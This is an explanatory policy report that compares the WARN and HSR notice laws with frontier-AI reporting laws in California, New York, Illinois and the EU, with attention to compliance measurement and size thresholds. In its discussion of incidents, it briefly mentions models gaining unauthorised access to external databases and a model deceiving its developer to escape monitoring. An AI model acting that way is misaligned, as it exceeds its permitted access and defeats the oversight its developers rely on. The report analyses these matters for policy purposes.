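# What compliance with plant-closing and merger notice laws teaches about AI reporting duties

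## What the two notice laws and today's AI reporting laws require

A notice law requires a firm to tell an authority, or the people affected, about an event. An advance-notice law requires this before the event happens. Two such laws in the United States cover major business decisions. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 (WARN) makes larger employers give 60 days' notice before they close a plant or lay off many workers at one site. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (HSR) makes companies report large mergers to the federal antitrust agencies and then wait before they complete the deal. Economists, lawyers and government auditors have studied both laws for decades, and their work shows much about which firms report, which don't, and what the recipients do with the reports.

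California and the European Union have notice laws in force for the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence systems, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws is old enough to have much of a record. The record of the older plant-closing and merger laws is a useful substitute only as far as the duties are similar.

### WARN: sixty days before a closing

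Congress first took up a bill on plant-closing notice in 1973 and passed one 15 years later. President Reagan let it become law without his signature, and it took effect in February 1989. According to the Congressional Research Service primer *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, the law applies to employers with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers. Part-timers include anyone who averages under 20 hours a week or has worked for the firm for fewer than 6 of the last 12 months, so a recent full-time hire counts as part-time. The law also applies to employers with 100 or more employees who together work at least 4,000 hours a week. It does not cover ordinary government bodies.

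A covered employer owes notice when it plans one of three things at a single site:

- a plant closing in which at least 50 employees lose their jobs
- a mass layoff of at least 50 employees who make up at least 33% of the site's workforce
- a mass layoff of 500 or more, whatever share of the workforce that is

Job loss here means an involuntary termination, a layoff of more than six months, or a cut in hours of more than half in each month of a six-month period. Part-time workers do not count toward the 50, 33% or 500 thresholds, but they are entitled to notice when it is due.

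Together, the two layoff tests set a threshold that depends on the size of the site. At a site with up to about 150 workers, the employer owes notice once a layoff reaches 50 people. Between about 150 and 1,500 workers, the threshold is 33 percent of the workforce, so an employer can lay off 197 people at a site of 600 without notice, but not 198. Above that size, the threshold is 500 people, which is a tenth of the staff at a site of 5,000. Layoffs at different sites of the same company are not added together, so a firm could lay off 40 people at each of 20 sites without giving notice.

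The law treats all job losses at a site within 30 days as one event. Its aggregation rule also adds together layoffs within 90 days that are each too small to require notice, and applies the threshold to the total, unless the employer can show that the layoffs had separate and unrelated causes. An employer that announces a four-month layoff and later extends it past six months may have owed notice from the beginning, unless it could not have foreseen the extension.

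The employer must send written notice 60 days ahead to each affected worker (or the union, where there is one), the state office that runs "rapid response" services for laid-off workers, and the chief elected official of the local government. The notice must describe the planned action, state whether it is permanent or temporary, give the expected date and name a company official to contact. The federal Department of Labor does not receive the notice. It may write regulations and give advice, but it cannot investigate or enforce, and it keeps no national file of notices, which makes compliance hard to measure.

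The employer needs no one's approval to close, and a court cannot stop the closing. Notice gives workers time to look for another job or arrange retraining, and gives the state time to organise help. An employer that gives short notice without an excuse the law allows owes each worker back pay and benefits for the missing days, up to 60, and may also owe a civil fine of $500 a day. Workers, their unions or local governments must sue in federal court to collect.

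Some states go further than the federal law. New York requires 90 days' notice instead of 60, covers employers with as few as 50 full-time workers in the state, and applies starting at 25 job losses. In 2007 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the federal notice period to 90 days and require notice to the Secretary of Labor, but the Senate never acted on it.

### HSR: file, then wait

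Congress passed HSR in 1976 because the government often had to challenge mergers after the companies had already combined, and separating them could take many years. El Paso Natural Gas bought a rival pipeline company in 1957 and the Justice Department sued that same year, but the separation was not complete until 1974. HSR lets the government review a deal before it closes.

Whether a deal needs a filing depends mainly on the value of what the buyer will hold afterwards. Congress set the threshold at $50 million in 2000 and tied it to the growth of the economy, and since February 2026 it has been $133.9 million. Deals between $133.9 million and $535.5 million need a filing only if, roughly, one side has annual sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the size of the companies doesn't matter. The act exempts certain kinds of deal,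 such as purchases of goods in the ordinary course of business.

Both sides then file a form with the Federal Trade Commission and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice, and the buyer pays a fee. The filing starts a waiting period, during which the companies may not complete the deal. It lasts 30 days for most mergers and 15 for a cash tender offer (a public bid to buy shares for cash). If the agencies do nothing, the companies may close the deal when the period ends, and the agencies may also end the period early. An agency that wants more information can issue what is usually called a second request. The companies then cannot close until they have supplied the material and another 30 days have passed (10 for a cash tender offer). Large companies commonly spend months on their answer.

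These rules govern reporting. Whether a merger is legal depends on Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which forbids acquisitions of any size that may substantially lessen competition. The agencies can sue to undo a deal under $133.9 million even though it needs no filing. They can also sue over a deal that has completed its waiting period, because HSR expressly preserves their right to sue at any time. To stop a deal from closing, an agency has to ask a federal court for an injunction.

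The two laws therefore give notice to different people. WARN notifies the people who will bear the loss, none of whom can prevent it. HSR filings go only to the agencies that could go to court, and they stay confidential unless they come up in a legal proceeding. The penalties also differ. Under HSR, a company that completes a merger without filing, or before the waiting period ends, risks a civil penalty of more than $50,000 a day. Under both laws, however, the firm itself decides on the event that must be reported, and it can work out beforehand, with ordinary arithmetic, whether it has to report.

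### The AI laws in December 2026

The AI laws measure size by the amount of computation used to train a model. Training consists of calculations that adjust the model's internal numerical settings, called weights. Engineers count these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to the federal government until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

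The order is no longer in force, but California's law uses the same threshold, and New York and Illinois copied it from California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026.

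New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in 2025. When Governor Hochul signed it that December, she objected that it lacked "adequate specificity" and agreed changes with the legislature. According to a law firm's briefing, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they bring the act into line with California's law. The rewritten text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Most of its reporting duties begin on 1 January 2027, and its duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

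The fourth law is the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. As of December 2026, only the laws in the first and last rows of this table are binding. The Illinois row describes the version of the bill that the state Senate passed.

| Law | Who is covered | Training run | Release | Incident | Who receives incident reports | Maximum penalty |
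|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million revenue | No notice | Public report on the developer's website, before or at release | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable public authority | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
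| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | No notice | As in California | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable public authority | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
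| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | No notice | As in California | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General; for 24-hour reports, a suitable public authority | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
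| EU, AI Act (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of reaching the line, or of knowing that the model will reach it | No release notice; public summary of training content, and technical documents on request | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

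No American state requires a developer to announce a training run. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run above 10^26 FLOP, but it doesn't have to report the run itself. In the EU, by contrast, Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, and Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks. The two weeks can start before training ends because, as the act's preamble notes, developers have to allocate computing power in advance and can therefore know that a model will cross the threshold. The provider may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes 10^25 as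 the act's threshold for general-purpose models, which is a little loose because providers of smaller general-purpose models also have duties, though lighter ones that don't include notification.

The three states use nearly identical wording for releases. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before, or at the same time as, it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. The report must give a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also describe how far outside evaluators took part and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A company can include all this in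 the "system card" that developers already tend to publish with a new model. No authority receives the report before the public does, and there is no waiting period between publishing the report and releasing the model.

A model that the company keeps for its own use needs no such report. This gap matters because developers now use their strongest models internally, sometimes long before release. The states fill it by requiring large frontier developers to send the authority a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the alternative schedule and informs the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in writing, while New York's office has to agree to it. Cal OES takes both these summaries and incident reports through one online portal, linked from its page *Transparency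 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

The states differ most on how quickly developers must report incidents. All three use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours and start counting earlier, when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Article 55 of the EU act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The act doesn't set a number of days for these providers, but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 allows between 2 and 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm.

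In all three states, every frontier developer must report incidents, while the civil penalties apply only to large ones. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold must report an incident by the deadline but faces none of these penalties if it does not. The American maximums are small beside the European one, which is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

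New York and Illinois also require a filing that describes the company rather than an event. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement listing its names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The statement must be renewed every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and the penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day in both states. The statements contain nothing about models, but they give the authority a list of the companies from which it should expect reports, which neither WARN nor HSR provides. Only New York exempts accredited colleges engaged in academic research, according to a side-by-side comparison by the consultancy KPMG (2026).

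### Federal rules and pre-emption

No federal law requires AI developers to report training runs, releases or incidents in general, and none yet overrides the state laws. President Trump promised a national standard in an executive order of December 2025, and the White House published its outline for one in March 2026. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counts two earlier attempts in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, both of which failed. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft that would suspend state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft followed in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would also override state laws, but it would put a duty of care on AI firms and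 let the federal government block models it considers unsafe, a power that would go well beyond anything in the state laws.

Neither draft had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the November midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but considers a federal standard a possible result.

The case for pre-emption rests largely on the cost of complying with 50 different regimes. For reporting duties, that case looks weak so far, since New York and Illinois adopted California's definitions almost word for word. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes "signs of an emerging consensus" around publishing safety frameworks. Some differences remain, but a company can meet all three states' incident deadlines by reporting to each state within 72 hours of having reason to believe that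 an incident has occurred, and alerting a suitable public authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each state also lets its authority designate an equivalent federal reporting standard. A developer that declares it will follow that standard then meets the state's incident duty by doing so, though New York would still want a copy of each report.

### Three premises

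Comparing AI developers with factory owners and merging companies makes sense only if three things hold for both.

One assumption behind notice laws is that the firm knows first. Managers decide to close a plant before the workers hear of it, and merging companies negotiate in private. The assumption fits training runs well, because nobody outside the company sees its computing budget. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, also observe that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. The assumption is weaker for incidents. Ziosi and colleagues mention models that gained unauthorised access to external databases, and a database's owner may notice the intrusion before the developer does. One part of the definition of a critical safety incident concerns a model that deceives its developer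 to escape monitoring, and in that case the developer may be the last to find out. California's lawmakers seem to have seen part of this problem, since members of the public can file incident reports through the same mechanism as developers, and SB 53 protects employees who report dangers.

The firm must also have something to gain from silence, or it would disclose the information without a law. An employer may fear that its best workers will leave early and that its customers and lenders will lose confidence. Merging companies would rather avoid delay and a possible lawsuit. An AI developer that reports an incident invites bad publicity and closer scrutiny, which the states try to limit by exempting the reports from public-records laws. Developers already advertise their new models, but they might prefer not to disclose what their tests found. Similarly, the legislature found in SB 53 that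 the major developers already voluntarily publish frameworks explaining how they manage risk, but that not all report consistently enough.

The third premise, that the recipient can do something useful with the information, is the hardest to assume for AI. A worker with 60 days' warning can look for a job, and an antitrust agency can go to court. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. But SB 53 gives it no power to halt a release or order a repair, and the Attorney General can sue only over breaches of the act's own duties, such as a failure to report. A report might still help if officials warn other developers or use it when they write the next law. In the EU, the Commission can act on a notice directly by restricting a model or having it withdrawn from the market.

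Layoffs, mergers, training runs and releases are also all planned. The firm knows the date and approximate size beforehand, so a law can require advance notice and set a numerical threshold. Incidents are unplanned, so a law can only require a report afterwards, and someone inside the company has to judge, often with little information, whether what happened meets the definition. The evidence from WARN and HSR therefore applies most directly to training runs and releases and is a looser guide for incidents. Yet of these three AI events, American states require developers to report only incidents to the government. For a release, developers must publish a web page on the day, and for a training run they don't have to notify anyone.

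## Measuring compliance: how many events that should be reported are reported

Federal statistics for 2001 listed 1,974 closings and layoffs that appeared to require notice under WARN. Federal statisticians matched these events by employer to the notices states had received and found notices for only 717 of them, or 36%, according to *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). Comparing totals would have missed this gap, because employers sent the states 5,349 notices that year.

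People often confuse four measures of how well a notice law works. Coverage is the share of all events of a given kind that the law requires firms to report. The compliance rate is the share of covered events that firms report. Timeliness is the share of notices filed as early as the law requires, and accuracy is how closely a notice matches what then happened. Results can be good on one measure and bad on another. For example, if few firms file but all of those file on time, timeliness is high even though compliance is low.

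Timeliness is the easiest to measure because the dates are usually on the notices. Measuring coverage and the compliance rate requires a count of events from a source other than the notices.

### How GAO measured WARN

GAO took its independent count of large layoffs from the Mass Layoff Statistics programme of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). State computers searched unemployment insurance records for any workplace where at least 50 people had filed new claims within five weeks. State officials then telephoned the employer to ask how many people had lost their jobs, why, for how long, and whether the site was closing. Workers file claims because they need the money, so a large layoff would normally appear in the records even if the employer had given no advance notice.

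GAO first used these data for a study of events in 1990. Morra (1993), in *Dislocated Workers*, presented the results to a Senate subcommittee. In 11 states GAO found 194 closings and 1,412 layoffs of 50 or more workers. WARN appeared to cover 149 of the closings and 235 of the layoffs. GAO found no notice in the states' files for 54% of the 149 closings. It did not check the files for notices of the layoffs.

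The 2003 study covered the whole country and matched both kinds of event. BLS worked down from all the events of 2001 to the covered ones:

- 8,350 events in total, made up of 1,253 closings and 7,097 layoffs
- minus 3,210 layoffs of 50 to 499 people that fell short of a third of the workforce
- minus 1,120 events where the employer's size was unknown
- minus 491 at employers that had fewer than 100 workers or were not private
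- minus 1,555 for reasons that the law exempts, mostly seasonal work

That leaves 1,974 covered events, or 24% of the total. WARN covered 82% of closings but only 13% of layoffs. Employers gave notice of 46% of the covered closings and 26% of the covered layoffs. Multiplying coverage by compliance shows that employers gave required notice of about 9% of all closings and mass layoffs in the country.

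| Measure | 1990 events, 11 states (Morra) | 2001 events, all states (GAO) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 24% (closings 77%, layoffs 17%) | 24% (closings 82%, layoffs 13%) |
| Compliance rate | 46% for closings; layoffs not measured | 36% (closings 46%, layoffs 26%) |
| Timeliness | 71% by the date on the notice; 46% by the date the state received it | 68% by the date on the notice |
| Accuracy | Not measured | Not measured; about 90% of notices were complete |

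Compliance for closings was 46% in both studies. The samples differ, so the exact match is partly luck, but it gives no sign that employers got better at reporting closings over the decade.

Coverage depends heavily on which events are counted. Morra told the senators that WARN excluded 64% of large layoffs, which is right if the total leaves out the 762 layoffs at small employers, at employers of unknown size and in seasonal work. With those included, the law excluded 83%. Coverage also differs when measured by workers. In 2001, covered events made up 24% of mass layoffs and closings but involved about 661,000 of the 1.75 million people who lost jobs in them, or 38%.

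### How far to trust the 36%

GAO was careful to write that events "appear" to meet the law's criteria. It could not call employers to check because BLS had promised them confidentiality.

Some of the errors understate employers' compliance. The federal series counted layoffs that lasted more than 30 days, while WARN generally applies only to those longer than six months. BLS took out seasonal layoffs, which would have removed many of the short ones, but it listed no deduction for other short layoffs. Some of the 948 "covered" layoffs therefore probably required no notice, which may explain part of the gap between layoffs and closings.

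The matching may also have missed notices. BLS matched on the employer's name and the state, so a notice that a subsidiary filed under its own name could easily have gone unmatched. If just 5% of the 4,632 unmatched notices belonged to covered events that BLS had marked as unreported, the compliance rate would rise from 36% to about 48%. Most of the unmatched notices probably have other explanations. The law encourages employers to give notice even when they don't have to, three states sent GAO other kinds of notice mixed in with the WARN ones, and six sent 18 months' worth. Krolikowski and Lunsford (2022), in *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, later found that about 40% of the employers in their collection of WARN notices expected to lay off fewer than 50 people, which is below the federal threshold. They attributed this partly to stricter state laws and partly to confusion.

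Matching by name can also err the other way, because a notice from a company with several sites in a state might be matched to an event at the wrong site. Some of the 1,120 events of unknown size may be covered, but even if all of them were, coverage would rise only to 37%.

GAO also used state files to judge whether employers had notified everyone they had to, so it could have missed employers that told their workers but not the state. When GAO asked for copies of 600 notices, the states could not supply 40, either because they had lost or destroyed them or because no notice had ever existed and officials had learned of the layoff some other way, such as from a newspaper.

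Employers also avoided giving notice in ways the law did not clearly forbid. Some paid workers instead of notifying them, and others asked workers to waive their claims, sometimes in return for severance. Workers might lose little by this, but the state had less chance to help them before they left. The law's exceptions for sudden events explain much less of the missing notice, since they shorten the notice period without removing the duty to give notice.

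The 36% figure is a fair estimate of how often the state received a notice, but the share of employers that broke the law was probably below 64%. The figure for closings is more reliable because short layoffs and the one-third rule barely affect it. More than half of covered closings also had no notice on file.

### Did the law increase notice at all?

A compliance rate of 36% doesn't show the law's effect, because some employers would have given notice anyway. To estimate that effect, Addison and Blackburn (1994), in *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, used a national survey that asks people who have lost their jobs whether they received written notice and how far in advance. They compared 1983–88, when notice was mostly voluntary, with 1989–91 and found that the law had at most a small effect on notice of the required length. In another article that year, they reported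 that the quantity of notice had not increased.

The earlier data stopped too soon, but *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski, 2024) applied the same method to later rounds of the survey, with about 45,000 workers who had lost jobs between 1986 and 2021. The share with at least 30 days' written notice rose from about 9% in 1990–91 to about 20% in 1992–93 and stayed at the higher level. Both percentages look low because the survey includes people from small firms and small layoffs, which WARN never covered.

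The paper suggests that the law, which took effect in February 1989, started to work only in 1992 because employers did not know about it or doubted that anyone would enforce it. A third of the employers in GAO's first study were unaware of the law's provisions or unclear about them, and workers filed few lawsuits before 1991. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the law applied to the whole country at once, which leaves no comparison group. The rise appeared in every region, as the paper notes, but another nationwide change in those years could have produced the same pattern.

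State laws offer a better comparison, because they began at different times. Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski found no clear rise in notice in three large states that passed their own laws. Malik and Rabier (2025), in *A Word of WARN-ing*, pooled seven such states and estimated that the laws raised a displaced worker's chance of getting at least 30 days' notice by about 4 percentage points. Both findings can be right, because a 4-point rise would be hard to see in one state's survey answers.

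The delay matters for anyone who wants to judge the AI laws early. Addison and Blackburn dismissed WARN based on its first three years, a period that for California's SB 53 ends in December 2028.

### The layoff count disappears

Nobody can repeat GAO's calculation for a recent year, because the federal layoff series no longer exists. It began in 1984, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Mass Layoffs Report Out of Work*. It lost its funding in 1992, two years after the events in GAO's first study. The Department of Labor revived it in the mid-1990s, but that funding ran out on 31 December 2002 and the series stopped again (BLS 2003). BLS had resumed it by September 2003, when GAO published its second study. BLS (2013) listed it among the programmes it would eliminate to meet that year's across-the-board budget cuts, and the figures end in May 2013.

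The remaining source is the notices themselves, which have no federal archive. Krolikowski and Lunsford gathered almost 75,000 of them from 33 states and were still updating their public dataset, *Advance Layoff Notice Data from the WARN Act* (2026), in June 2026. By comparing the notices with broader figures on job loss, they estimate that about 10% of workers in mass layoffs and closings were in events that the law covered and the employer reported. GAO's numbers give a similar figure, 9% of events. But such figures are the product of coverage and compliance. If the share fell to 5%, nobody could tell from the notices whether employers had stopped complying or had shifted to layoffs that the law doesn't cover.

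The notices are good evidence on timeliness. Krolikowski and Lunsford found that in a typical month between 1996 and 2019, the median notice came about 60 days before the layoff. The median fell to 7 days in September 2001 and to about zero in March 2020, when the pandemic suddenly closed businesses. By January 2021 it was back to about 60.

Even when the median notice is 60 days, nearly half of all notices can be shorter. *How much notice did workers actually get?* (2026), from a small data seller called WARN Feed, found that 41% of the 2025 notices with usable dates gave less than 60 days. Only about half of the 61,431 notices in its archive had usable dates. It excluded 12,212 records in which the layoff came before the notice. Some of these may be late filings and others clerical mistakes, so the 41% could be too low. It could also be too high, because several states publish the day they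 received the notice, which can make a punctual employer look a few days late. This can make a large difference. In Morra's figures for 1990, 29% of employers were late by the date on the notice, but 54% of the same notices reached the state late.

Accuracy has had the least study. GAO tested notices for completeness by checking whether they contained the required items. *Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes* (Fallick, Foote and colleagues, 2024) linked notices from five states to Census Bureau employment records to learn whether the announced layoffs took place. It divided the largest fall in a workplace's employment over the next six months by the number of job losses in the notice. Its preliminary conclusion was that many announced layoffs did not fully happen. This doesn't necessarily mean that employers lied, since a firm may find a buyer or a new order after giving notice.

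### What could count AI events

The layoff series could be used to measure compliance because someone other than the employer recorded layoffs for reasons unrelated to WARN. Few such records exist for AI. Of the three kinds of event that AI laws cover, outsiders can now check releases fairly well, training runs only in part, and incidents hardly at all.

A company that sells access to a new model has good reason to announce it, so anyone can list the releases and look for the transparency report that California requires on or before the release date. Archived copies of the company's website can show when the report went up. It is harder to tell which releases the law covers. California's duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and developers seldom publish how much compute they used, so for some releases an outsider would not know whether a missing report is a violation.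 Models that go to a few selected customers may also leave no public record.

Only the EU requires a notice for training runs. Research groups such as Epoch AI estimate the computation used to train published models, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their average speed and the length of the run. Suppose a developer is thought to have used 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but ran at 35% of that speed on average. The total is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the true figure is between 3 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the estimate is enough to show that the developer owed the Commission a notice. The range also includes the American threshold of 10^26,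 so the estimate can't show whether the model is above it.

The EU's AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. An outsider could compare this list with the estimates to get a rough compliance rate for released models. A model kept inside the company would appear in neither the list nor the estimates unless the developer reported it.

Chip sales and cloud records could help with those hidden runs. Sales figures show roughly how much computing power a company could have, but the same chips also run experiments and answer users' questions, so the figures can show at most that a company was able to do a run of a given size. They are also less useful for Google, which trains its models largely on chips of its own design. A cloud provider knows much more, including how many chips each customer used and for how long. Its billing records are the nearest thing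 in AI to unemployment claims, since the provider keeps them in order to be paid. But these records are private, and they would miss developers that train in their own data centres.

Compliance is hardest to measure for incidents, the one kind of event that American states make developers report to the government. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw largely on news stories. They include many events too minor to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, and they are likely to miss a model that deceived its developer during an internal test. Developers' reports are confidential, so outsiders know neither how many incidents should be reported nor how many are. If California received three reports in a year, that could mean that only three incidents occurred, that the definition was narrow, or that developers did not report others.

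California has the beginnings of a second list, because members of the public can report incidents through the same mechanism as developers. Suppose that developers reported 20 incidents in a year, members of the public reported 10, and 5 were on both lists. Developers would then have reported 5 of the 10 incidents that the public reported, which suggests a compliance rate of about 50% and a total of about 40 incidents. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here, because serious incidents with many witnesses would tend to be on both lists, which would make the estimate of compliance too high. With numbers this small, a single extra match would also raise the estimate from 50% to 60%. Only Cal OES, the emergency office that receives both sets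 of reports, could do the calculation.

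## Size thresholds: what goes unseen below them and how firms stay there

WARN did not require notice for about three quarters of the closings and mass layoffs in 2001, in half of those cases because the layoff affected less than a third of the site's workforce. HSR also exempts most American mergers because they are too small.

Lawmakers exempt small events for two reasons. First, notices burden firms. A merger filing, for example, involves a fee, lawyers' bills and usually a month's wait. Second, agencies have limited staff. In 2020 companies reported 1,637 mergers and the agencies investigated 169 of them (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025, *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*). A witness warned senators in 1975 that even a threshold of $100 million in company sales or assets would bring in "literally thousands of transactions which have no legally significant anticompetitive impact" (quoted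 in Wollmann, 2020, *How to Get Away with Merger*).

The witness was using size as a stand-in for harm. The economist Wollmann offers a counterexample. Suppose every city has two competing establishments, each worth $80 million, and the reporting threshold is $90 million. One owner could buy out the other in every city, turning the whole industry into local monopolies, and no company would have to file.

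The agencies can sue over small mergers as well as large ones, so the exemption matters only if they don't hear about small deals in other ways, such as from the trade press or an angry customer. A 2001 change in the law let Wollmann test whether they hear about these deals.

### What happened when the merger threshold rose

Before 2001, HSR exempted deals worth less than $15 million. A separate test exempted targets with under $10 million in assets, so the effective threshold was somewhere between $10 million and $15 million. In February 2001 the threshold rose to $50 million, and notifications fell by 70%.

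*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compared about 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. It compared newly exempt deals with deals above $50 million, which companies still had to report. It also compared deals between competitors (firms with the same four-digit industry code) with all other deals. Cheaper credit would have increased newly exempt deals of both kinds, and a trend toward buying rivals would have increased large deals between competitors too. Only a loss of antitrust scrutiny should have increased newly exempt deals between competitors in particular, so Wollmann estimated how much more these rose than changes in the other three groups would predict.

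Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell by about 90%, to almost zero, while investigations of larger deals continued to track the number of mergers. Small mergers between competitors rose by an estimated 324 a year. The main chart, reproduced in the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), shows newly exempt deals between competitors diverging sharply from those between other firms after 2001.

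The estimate held up when Wollmann dropped all deals above $150 million, which halved the comparison group, and when he left out software, which accounted for about a tenth of the exempt mergers between competitors. In his online appendix (2018), Wollmann estimates that the firms acquired in the extra deals over ten years had total revenue of $53 billion to $61 billion in 2018 dollars. The $407 billion figure that often appears beside this one covers all exempt mergers between competitors from 1994 to 2011, including those too small to report even under the old threshold, so most of it is unrelated to the amendment.

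The increase of 324 mergers a year is much larger than the number the agencies acted against directly. From 1994 to 2011 they took 825 formal enforcement actions against mergers, or about 46 a year for deals of every size, and they blocked about 13 deals a year before the amendment and 9 after it. The extra mergers therefore can't mainly be deals that officials would otherwise have stopped. If the estimate is right, the duty to report worked mainly by discouraging companies from proposing deals, an effect that counts of filings or lawsuits would not have shown.

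Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that the higher threshold led to more mergers but denied that the paper showed any harm. He mainly objected to the industry codes, because two funeral homes in different states have the same code but no customers in common. He cites an older set of 80 price-fixing cases, in 52 of which the four-digit industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market. Many of the 324 extra mergers a year may therefore have joined firms that never competed. Companies might also have been avoiding the cost and delay of a review, or the risk that an agency would wrongly challenge a harmless deal. Stapp added that the agencies blocked too few mergers, before or after 2001, to show whether the amendment changed that number.

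The objection about markets is sound, and Wollmann concedes in the later paper that the industry codes are much broader than the markets a court would use. The point about review costs is also fair, because a company buying a rival can expect more questions than one buying a company it doesn't compete with, even if the merger is harmless. The pattern in the data could therefore come from harmless deals too. The 2019 study is strong evidence that the threshold changed what firms did, but it doesn't show whether customers were worse off as a result.

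### Kidney clinics

Wollmann's second study covers dialysis, an industry where he could observe the markets and the harm directly. Patients need about three sessions a week and rarely travel more than 20 miles, so clinics compete locally. A typical clinic is worth about $4 million, so a chain can buy a rival with a dozen clinics and stay far below the threshold. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, largely sets prices, so clinics compete for patients on quality.

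The data cover more than 4,300 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, about half of them exempt. The threshold applies to the whole deal, so similar clinics could fall on either side of it. With a threshold of $75 million, the sale of a chain of 18 clinics would be exempt and the sale of a chain of 20 would not. Merger filings are confidential, so Wollmann used the size of each chain to predict whether its sale needed one. He then checked the predictions against public records and found a filing for 99% of the purchases he predicted were reportable and for under 1% of the rest.

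Antitrust agencies use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) to measure how much competition a purchase removes. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent, of all the firms in a market. A merger raises it by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If a county's only two clinics each have half the patients, a merger raises the index by 2 × 50 × 50 = 5,000 points. Under their guidelines at the time, the agencies presumed that a rise of more than 200 points in a highly concentrated market was likely to increase market power.

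Among reportable purchases, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted more often the more a purchase raised this index. It almost never intervened where the buyer had no clinic nearby. When a purchase raised the index by about 2,000 points, the FTC made the companies sell a clinic to someone else nearly 75% of the time, and close to 90% for the most harmful purchases. Among exempt purchases, the rate stayed near zero however much the index rose, even for purchases that created monopolies. A preference for large cases doesn't seem to explain this gap, since deal size made no difference to how often the FTC acted on the deals it knew about.

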